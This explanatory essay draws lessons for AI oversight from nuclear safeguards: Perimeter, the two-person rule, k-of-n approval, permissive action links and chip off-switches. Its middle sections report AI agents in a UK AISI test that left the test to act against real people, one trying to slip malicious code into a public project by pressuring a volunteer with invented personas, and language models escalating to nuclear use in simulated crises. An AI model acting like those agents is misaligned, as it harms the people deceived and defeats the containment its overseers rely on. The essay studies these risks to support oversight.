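Several governments have since promised not to hand the decision to machines. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year, before a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual US defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, or the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

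In late 2026 these are still political commitments and a statement of policy. None provides for inspections, and Russia, which has Perimeter, is not a party to any of them. They also came mostly from states with nuclear forces that are hard to destroy. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that such states will see little advantage in automation and that states with vulnerable arsenals will accept more risk. If that is right, the governments that have made these pledges gave up the least by doing so, and North Korea would give up much more. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that some scholars have nonetheless called for an American Dead Hand.

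Perimeter, as most former officials describe it, would satisfy a promise that a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the officers in the bunker make it. The American promise is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Russia's satellite warning system shows why this matters. Ryabikhin reports that its designers first planned a visual channel, through which an operator would help evaluate what the satellites detected, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. The operator can still object that a warning is an error, but the threat level changes automatically.

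A person with full authority to override a machine may still not do so. In 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that the crew that shot down the British aircraft had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* recounts that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a usually reliable machine over one's own judgment.

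One remedy is to have the machine display what it measured and leave the interpretation to people. Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had only detected a flash. An AI developer could easily apply this remedy to its alerts. An alert that reads "400 gigabytes left this server in five minutes" gives the engineer on duty more reason to think than "theft in progress" does.

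### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

A machine that only checks fixed conditions can't show how AI would exercise judgment over nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) at King's College London studied this by having three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

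On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was a mistake.

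Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games. Payne counts the use of nuclear weapons separately.

| Share of its games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

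All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum, although Payne describes these as GPT-5.2's own choices in some footnotes. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

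The most important result for delegation is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have judged it safe, perhaps too passive.

There are good reasons not to read these rates as predictions. Payne ran only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The prompts gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and a model playing such a character may have been following its prompt. The simulation scored territory and produced a winner every time, and no real lives were at risk. No humans played the same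 game for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. More capable models have since replaced the three Payne tested.

The models in the game played heads of state, so everything they did was authorized. The experiment therefore provides evidence about recklessness, but little about whether an AI system would act without an order.

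### AI agents that exceed their authority

AI developers already use their systems as subordinates. An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. When a developer gives an agent passwords, network access and permission to run code, it delegates ability, as a state does when it gives a crew assembled and unlocked weapons. The agent's authority comes from its instructions, which are usually much less precise than a launch order.

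In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had acted outside one of its tests against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Agents acted outside the test in 10 of the runs, about 8%, and took 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

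The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

These figures don't measure how often agents overstep in deployment. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which ordinary users can't do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

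The independent evaluator METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

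### Why an agent differs from a launch crew or a relay

A relay either passes on a signal or fails to, and a launch crew follows a tested checklist that it has rehearsed. Both can go wrong, and a false reading could involve Perimeter's duty officers when no attack had happened. But the mistake would end in one of the few outcomes the designers had planned for, so they could study each one in advance.

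An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. If one route is blocked, it looks for another. This makes agents useful, but the new route may be one that nobody thought to forbid. AISI had not told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It had previously been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

This makes "never without authorization" harder to define. Feaver's unauthorized user knows that no order has come and fires anyway. An agent may exceed its authority while doing the task its operator set, and it can be unclear afterwards whether it disobeyed or followed a badly written instruction. People reinterpret instructions too, as LeMay did, but he was one general whose views were known to his superiors. A developer may run thousands of copies of the same model, and a situation that leads one copy to overstep will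 probably affect the others similarly. Agents can also build on one another's misconduct. In AISI's test, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

### What error rate would be low enough?

Suppose a developer gives its agents standing permission to take consequential actions without asking each time. Let *N* be the number of tasks they perform in a year, *e* the chance per task that an agent attempts something seriously harmful and unauthorized, and *s* the share of those attempts that other safeguards fail to stop. The expected number of harmful acts per year is *N · e · s*.

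A large developer might run a million such tasks a year. To keep the yearly chance of a serious unauthorized act below 1%, it must keep *e · s* below one in 100 million. If other safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts, the agents can attempt such an act no more than once in a million tasks. American weapon designers use a limit of about that size for the chance that a warhead detonates in an accident.

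No present test comes close to showing this. When a test produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of runs, at the usual 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about three million clean runs to show a rate below one in a million. The 44 clean runs of the five well-behaved models in AISI's test are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

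More runs would help less than this arithmetic implies, because it holds only if the tests resemble the agent's actual work. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines shows how much can depend on a condition that a tester might leave out. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and the developer has to start testing again with each new model. The most serious failures are the hardest to test for, because nobody can safely give an agent a real opportunity to cause a disaster.

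Standing permissions are easier to defend when the agent can do little damage. An agent that can only disconnect the developer's own machines from the network might handle 1,000 alerts a year and disconnect a machine wrongly in 1% of them. If each mistake costs $100,000, the errors cost $1 million a year. The agent is worth that cost if it prevents a $1 billion theft that would otherwise have had more than a one in 1,000 chance of happening that year. A 1% failure rate is acceptable here, although it is ten thousand times higher than one in a million, and a few thousand trials can measure it.

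This works only if the agent has no other abilities, and its instructions can't guarantee that. The limit has to be built into the network and the passwords, where the agent cannot change it. AISI likewise concluded from its own incident that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

For larger decisions, a developer could copy Perimeter as most accounts describe it. In those accounts, the system stays off until a senior person activates it, and it then checks several conditions before giving the decision to a named human. An AI agent activated in the same way could watch for an attack and, if the executives did not answer, authorize the engineer on duty to shut down a service that customers depend on. Even with Perimeter's shortest reported wait, 15 minutes, this arrangement is too slow for a theft of model weights, so the agent would have to block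 the transfer first and let a person decide whether to restore it.

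## The two-person rule and other requirements for joint approval

An engineer who decides alone whether to reopen a blocked connection may misjudge the situation or be working with a thief. Nuclear forces have the same worry about everyone who comes near a weapon, so they use the two-person rule, under which no one can carry out or have access to a critical step alone.

### How US forces apply the rule

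The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives a detailed public version of the rule. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each must have passed a reliability screening and safety training, and must know the task well enough to notice promptly if another does something wrong. Anyone who notices this must stop it at once and report it.

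Giving one person alone an opportunity to tamper with a weapon violates the two-person rule, even if no tampering occurs. Opportunity is easier to police than tampering, because tampering may leave no visible trace.

Other provisions make it harder for the second person to become a formality:

- Two people who both have only interim certification may not form a team.
- A guard who controls entry to a zone may not count as the second person for someone inside it.
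- The people who store tamper-evident seals may not be the people who install them.
- The Department of Defense bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers sensitive information about weapons' vulnerability to unauthorized use, from two-person teams that can reach a weapon. A partner could hardly be expected to catch a wrong act by someone with that knowledge.

Teams may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises do not count as emergencies.

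The Personnel Reliability Program determines who may join a team. According to the Department of Defense handbook, candidates go through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, checks of their personnel file and qualifications, and an interview. Officials re-evaluate members periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

Launching a missile takes two people as well. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. A crew's key turn counts as only one vote. According to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, two different votes enable a launch of Minuteman III, the land-based US missile. A squadron has five launch centers and 50 missiles. As a launch officer in the early 1970s, Bruce Blair was responsible for ten missiles and was backup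 for 40 more, according to the National Park Service. A crew that wanted to launch without an order would therefore need help from a second crew in another launch center, although the president needs no second vote to give the order.

Crews have not always followed the rule. Blair (2015) wrote that they had long slept on duty "in blatant violation" of it while the Air Force knowingly ignored this. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, later decided to let one officer nap so that it could save money by using fewer crews. To compensate, in 1977 it added an unlock code that the crew would receive only with a launch order. The claim about earlier violations rests largely on Blair's own testimony, but he quotes a declassified official history that confirms the reason for the code.

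The relaxed rule still required both crew members to be awake when the launch center's blast door was open, and some crews broke that requirement too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2013 officers at two bases left the door open while a crewmate slept.

### Stopping a wrongdoer and catching a mistake

The two-person rule is supposed to block a lone wrongdoer and catch honest errors. The second person has to be honest, present and awake to block a wrongdoer, and also has to understand the task and judge it independently to catch an error.

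Launch keys protect much better against a rogue officer than against a false order. An officer who wants to start a war cannot do it alone, but two honest officers who receive the same convincing false order will probably both turn their keys. They are expected to check that the order is genuine, but not to judge whether it is wise.

Unlike someone making a mistake, a wrongdoer can also look for ways around the rule, such as choosing a willing partner. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would join a theft. A thief with an assigned partner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a willing one. If he can choose from 19 colleagues, there is nearly a 2% chance that at least one is willing, though he risks exposure every time he asks. Assigning partners at random takes little effort and helps prevent collusion, but it does little to catch errors.

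### The k-of-n calculation

The two-person rule is one case of a k-of-n rule, under which an action goes ahead when at least *k* of *n* designated parties approve. (Engineers can also build such a threshold into cryptographic keys, for example to control AI chips.) Let *a* be the chance that a party approves a request that should be refused, and *b* the chance that a party withholds approval from a valid order. If the parties err independently, then

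wrongful action = Σ B(*n*, *i*) · *a*ⁱ · (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

missed order = Σ B(*n*, *j*) · *b*ʲ · (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

B(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* parties out of *n*. The second sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1 because that is the smallest number of refusals that can block an order. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.02, the results are:

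| Rule | Wrongful action | Missed order |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two (1-of-2) | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Both of two (2-of-2) | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Two of three (2-of-3) | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of five (3-of-5) | 0.001% | 0.008% |

The two rules with only two approvers show the usual conflict between always and never. Requiring both approvals makes wrongful action a hundred times rarer but almost doubles the missed orders, while accepting either approval does roughly the reverse.

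A 2-of-3 rule protects against both wrongful actions and missed orders better than a single approver does, but it requires more staff and time. Two people would have to make the same mistake for a wrongful action to go ahead, and one person who is ill or overcautious can't block an order, because the other two can still approve it.

Minuteman squadrons combine both kinds of rule. Both officers in a crew must agree, and the squadron needs votes from two of its five crews. If every officer had the error rates above, the squadron would launch wrongly in about one of every 10 million improper attempts and fail to carry out about one in 84,000 valid orders. These figures are illustrative, since nobody outside the Air Force knows the real error rates and the system has other features. Requiring both officers in a bunker to agree stops one officer from acting alone, and requiring votes from only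 two crews lets the squadron carry out an order after losing the other three.

### When one cause affects every approver

These results depend on the parties making mistakes independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. A forged message might reach all three approvers, or they might all rely on the same faulty report.

If there is a 0.2% chance that the same deception fools every approver when an improper request arrives, the chance of wrongful action under the 2-of-3 rule rises from 0.03% to about 0.23%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared deception, so adding approvers hardly helps, and a 3-of-5 rule lowers the chance only to 0.20%. A single approver exposed to the same deception would err 1.2% of the time, so the 2-of-3 rule is still about five times better, compared with more than 30 times better without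 the shared deception.

Common causes can also make a system miss valid orders. In October 2010, all five launch centers of a squadron in Wyoming lost normal communication with their 50 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that early evidence pointed to one mechanical part in the main communications system, which had put the centers' routine status checks out of step until the signals jammed one another. Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* that the disruption lasted nearly 45 minutes. Having five centers protected the squadron well against the loss of a crew, but did little to protect it against a fault in a system they all shared.

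Weapon designers try to avoid this problem by using different kinds of checks. The Department of Defense handbook describes two safety switches, called stronglinks, in each modern weapon. One responds to a signal that a human has to enter, and the other responds when the weapon follows its expected flight path. If one switch has a flaw, or the human makes a mistake, the other switch should still work. Two identical switches would be cheaper to build but might share a flaw.

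### Sagan on redundancy, and the replies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can leave a site less secure. He gave three reasons, which he called common-mode error (another name for common-cause failure), social shirking and overcompensation.

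An extra guard can cause a common-mode error because he might help an attacker. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an insider, the chance of at least one insider at a site is 0.5% with five guards and nearly 5% with fifty.

Joint approval reduces this danger, since one insider is not enough, but does not remove it. Moving from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 approval triples the rate of wrongful action, because three pairs of people can make the mistake instead of one. If any two of 20 authorized employees can approve, and a determined requester can ask them all, the rate reaches 1.7%, which is higher than with a single approver. Requests should therefore go to two or three named people, and a refusal should stay on record so that the requester can't simply try someone else.

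Social shirking is when people take less care because they believe someone else is checking. With the earlier figures, both approvers would have to become ten times as careless for 2-of-2 approval to be no better than one careful approver. But if the second approver signs without looking a quarter of the time, the chance of wrongful action rises from 0.01% to 0.26%, about as high as with the shared deception.

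Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, replied to Sagan with a case in which this sort of reliance was fatal. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently but had no clear view, so he reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Carroll distinguishes the logic of design from the logic of operation. In this case, neither of the two checks in the design worked in practice. His reply supports Sagan's conclusion, but his remedy is to change how people work rather than how many there are.

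Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they trust a safeguard. A developer with a 2-of-3 rule might let staff propose more dangerous actions, assuming the approvers will refuse the bad ones. With the common cause included, the rule lets through about a fifth as many improper requests as a single approver would, so a fivefold increase in such requests would cancel the benefit.

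In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms by simulating a generic security system that kept adding guards. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation like this can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real organizations get worse when they add people. Sagan's argument is best taken as a reason to check whether a second person improves safety, and it gives little support to the idea that one person would be safer.

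### Joint authorization inside AI developers

AI developers have adopted parts of the two-person rule to protect model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed five security levels based on interviews with 32 experts. The third is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and it contains most of the joint-approval measures:

- At least two people approve every change to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. No override feature or alternative route may let one person bypass this.
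- Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each full copy of the weights.
- At most 20 people have the ability to make copies.
- Employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, which is close to a civilian Personnel Reliability Program.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also called for two independent layers of security at this level and eight at the highest, with each layer expected to hold even if the others fail completely. Testers are supposed to attack each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system, which is a good way to find a check that only appears to provide a backup.

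RAND was mainly concerned with theft. A lone engineer could also do harm by altering a model that customers already use, so the two-person rule should cover such changes as well.

In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, along with stricter procedures for approving changes. It described these as practices that other security-conscious organizations already followed. The policy behind the controls excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, and defined them as people who already had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. Two-party authorization should make theft harder for these people too, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls would stop them.

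OpenAI tightened its security in 2026 as evidence grew that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes this capability as critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of weights among the new requirements. The list does not specify joint approval, though stronger protection of weights may include it.

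The two-person rule does not work for some secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on a valuable technique. Even if a developer requires two people to open a file, either of them can later tell someone else what was in it.

Joint approval also takes time, so it works for actions that can wait, such as copying weights or releasing a model, but not for emergency cut-offs, which are left to staff on duty.

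### Two employees under one chief executive

Whether two employees count as independent depends on who makes the bad request. If a colleague wants to steal the weights, a second employee with no stake in the theft is an obstacle. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues therefore often have something to report, though in these cases the data had already been taken.

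Two employees are less independent in their honest mistakes. They probably read the same test results, work to the same deadline and learned what counts as safe from the same people. Someone from another department who runs a separate test would provide a more independent check than a third employee from the same team, who would share most of these influences.

If the request comes from the chief executive, the two approvers may hardly be independent, because the chief executive can mislead both with the same briefing and dismiss either of them. The chance that they fail together may then be close to 100% instead of 0.2%. RAND recommends requiring an executive's signature to copy weights, but this does not help if the executive is the person pressing for the copy.

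A developer that wants protection from reckless leadership needs at least one approver whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, promote or keep uninformed. This could be someone who reports to the board and has direct access to the test data. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one such person isn't enough, because the other two approvers, both employees, can approve without them. Either the independent approver's consent has to be mandatory, which brings back the higher rate of missed orders, or most of the approvers have to be independent.

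### Two copies of one model

Developers may be tempted to use AI systems as approvers because they are fast and cheap. If each of two approvers wrongly approves with probability *a*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

*a*² + ρ · *a*(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.01, this gives 0.01% when the errors are independent and 1% when they are identical. Two copies of the same model given the same information are close to the second case, because only their instructions and some randomness in their output can make them differ.

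Models from different companies are more independent than that, but their errors are still correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, two approvers in the formula above would both be wrong 0.56% of the time, so the second would catch less than half of the first's errors.

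Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The three models count as about 1.4 judges, and adding more models with the same correlation (ρ) could never raise that number above 1.8. On a second dataset, about safety, the three models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, while a single model was right 71% of the time on average.

Other tests also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts, compared with a usual 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison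 with humans is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research, and because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Better models may make correlated errors a bigger problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as capability rises. None of these studies tested models as approvers of dangerous actions, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

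A weaker model from elsewhere might be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, openly available ones. But a vote that mixed both groups was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because the smaller models made more errors.

A human and a model are probably less likely to make the same mistake than two models are, provided the human doesn't simply defer to the model. The developer can have the human record a decision before seeing the model's, and can give the human and the model different evidence, as weapon designers do with the two stronglinks. If an AI agent made the request, its judgment shouldn't count as one of the approvals.

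## Permissive action links: separating possession from the power to use

A two-person rule does not stop someone who has a working weapon and is willing to break the rule. Engineers built permissive action links (PALs) for this case. The people who have the weapon do not normally have the code that unlocks it, so they need outside help to use it, even if nobody is watching them.

### What a PAL does and does not do

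A PAL depends on a separate communications system to deliver its unlock code. On American land-based missiles, the code arrives inside the launch order, which Blair (2020) describes in *Loose cannons* as about half the length of a tweet. The order also gives the war plan, the time of launch, and separate codes that let crews check that the message is genuine. If communications fail, the missiles stay locked, even if the order was valid.

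The right code unlocks a PAL whether the order comes from a president with good reasons, a president without any, or a general acting alone. According to Blair, the military, not the president, has always held the codes that authorize a launch. The president's codes prove his identity to the Pentagon. Under predelegation, the military distributed everything needed for a complete order among its commands. Blair reports that President Bill Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, ended predelegation around 1993 but did not take back the codes.

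The protection a lock gives therefore depends on who has the code. Suppose each headquarters with the code has a 70% chance of surviving an attack and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing it. With one headquarters, crews would be left without the code after 30% of attacks. With three, that falls to 2.7% if they survive or fail independently, but the yearly chance of misuse triples. A state with identical locks on all its weapons can still choose anything from assertive to delegative control by deciding who gets the code.

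The first PALs were mechanical combination locks. Later generations are electronic, accept longer codes and let commanders unlock one group of weapons without unlocking the rest. Some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

### American weapons in allied hands

In the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. American personnel had legal custody of the warheads, but allied crews operated many of the aircraft and missiles. Around the end of 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases. By the usual account, they found an allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew,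 a Los Alamos physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

President John F. Kennedy shared the committee's worries. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, he wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for PALs were under way. American officials wanted the locks to prevent "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

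Kennedy gave the order on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo listing four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stopping one mentally ill person from using a weapon.
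2. Meeting the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. Making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. The equipment could not fully achieve the fourth aim. He set out five programs covering different numbers of weapons. The smallest, for Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, would cost $2.9 million and finish in June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost $23.4 million and finish in August 1964.

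The Cuban missile crisis came four months after Kennedy's order, before the locks had reached the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without Kennedy's permission. This instruction was a poor substitute for a lock because it relied on someone at the site noticing the danger and acting in time.

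### Why the locks spread slowly

The Joint Chiefs had opposed the locks because they might prevent authorized use. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important. The word "permissive" was a concession to the military, since the original name had sounded more restrictive.

Wiesner thought the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He called getting the code to the crews "a communication and management problem" and said that any headquarters that could send an order to fire could send the code with it. If even that seemed too risky, the American officer guarding the weapon could hold the code, making the weapon as ready as an unlocked one. This option made the lock easier to accept because it let commanders undo most of its effect, leaving a lock that would stop an allied pilot but not the American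 officer.

PALs were a measure for "never", but they also let commanders keep weapons where they expected to need them. NATO planned to keep short-range nuclear weapons near the West German border, where a Soviet advance might quickly overrun them. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that locks made this less dangerous. Soviet troops could not use a weapon they captured, and neither could a desperate junior officer who was about to lose it.

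Adoption was still slow. In 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many short-range weapons still had no PALs. Installing them took about two more years. American bombers and land-based missiles had comparable controls by about 1977, but missile submarines did not get them until the late 1990s.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

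The locks on the Minuteman missiles may have been in place for years without restricting anyone. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the combinations to all zeros so that the locks could not interfere with a launch. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, assured Blair that he had personally seen to the locks. When Blair told him that everyone knew the combination, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair also recalled that his own launch checklist required crews to check that only zeros had been dialled in.

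When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, the Air Force denied it, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the reply, which *Foreign Policy* had seen.

Blair answered in 2015 by quoting official documents. A 1973 manual gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. Unlock codes first appeared in the March 1978 manual. Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 described a plan to remove the code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability."

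The official history is the best evidence, because its writers had no reason to help Blair. The passage he quotes does not give the digits, but it implies that until 1977 the crews had everything they needed to launch, which was his complaint. The denial could still be literally true, for example if the Air Force regarded the zeros as a neutral setting rather than a code. Even then, it would not address who could have launched the missiles.

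Some details of Blair's account need correcting. Bellovin points out that a PAL is part of the weapon, but the Minuteman lock controlled the missile that carried it. McNamara may also have remembered the matter as more settled than it was. In August 1963, more than a year after Kennedy's order, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on PALs for these missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report.

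Bellovin's further claim that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers goes too far, at least for the weapons in Europe, because the third aim in Wiesner's White House memo was to control "our own or allied military forces". But he is probably right that Congress would have been less willing to pay for locks if Kennedy had presented them as protection against American officers.

### Submarines without locks

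British missile submarines have long operated without a lock that needs a code from shore. Radio contact with a submerged vessel is difficult, and after an attack on London there might be nobody left to send a code. The prime minister's letter of last resort gives the captain instructions for this situation, but a captain who needed a code from London could not carry them out. Theft is also much less likely at sea than at an airfield, and no foreign crew has custody of the weapons.

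The Royal Navy also had a less practical reason for opposing locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that when the government's chief scientific adviser recommended them in the 1960s, the Navy objected to any suggestion that its officers might disobey clear orders. This is a weak argument against a safeguard, because even a loyal officer may fire without permission. Instead of locks, Britain relies on rules that require several crew members to act together.

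American submarines went without outside codes until the 1990s for similar reasons. Their later adoption of these codes shows that a submarine force can work with such a control, but Britain should not necessarily copy it, since the United States has more ways to get a message out after an attack.

### A start switch for large AI training runs

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite PALs as a precedent for locking the chips that train and run AI models. They favour controls on chips because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share.

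Under the proposal, manufacturers would modify AI chips to start a large job only after every designated party has signed it cryptographically. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Each would assess the risk of a planned training run and approve or veto it. Even a developer that owned the entire data center could not start the run without every party's approval.

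Sastry and colleagues describe PALs as locks that require several authorized people. This description conflates two controls, because one person can hold a PAL code and a separate rule usually requires a second person. Their start switch combines the lock and the rule.

They call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. One developer would find it harder to impose a serious risk on everyone else, but each party with a veto would gain enormous power. They note that well-meant veto rights have blocked desirable projects in other fields. If five parties each wrongly and independently refused 2% of acceptable runs, requiring unanimity would block nearly one in ten of those runs.

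Confidentiality is another problem. The parties can't judge a training run without knowing a good deal about it, but some details are trade secrets, and every additional person who knows them could leak them. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into cryptographic proofs that would confirm a particular fact about a run without revealing anything else.

### How far the hardware has got

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, offers a detailed design for the lock itself. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would handle a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or passing data along, and would need permission to keep doing it:

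1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and does no work.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to an outside authorizer.
3. The authorizer returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops until it receives a new licence.

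Petrie made the chips stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place and has no internet connection. Ten thousand of the blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

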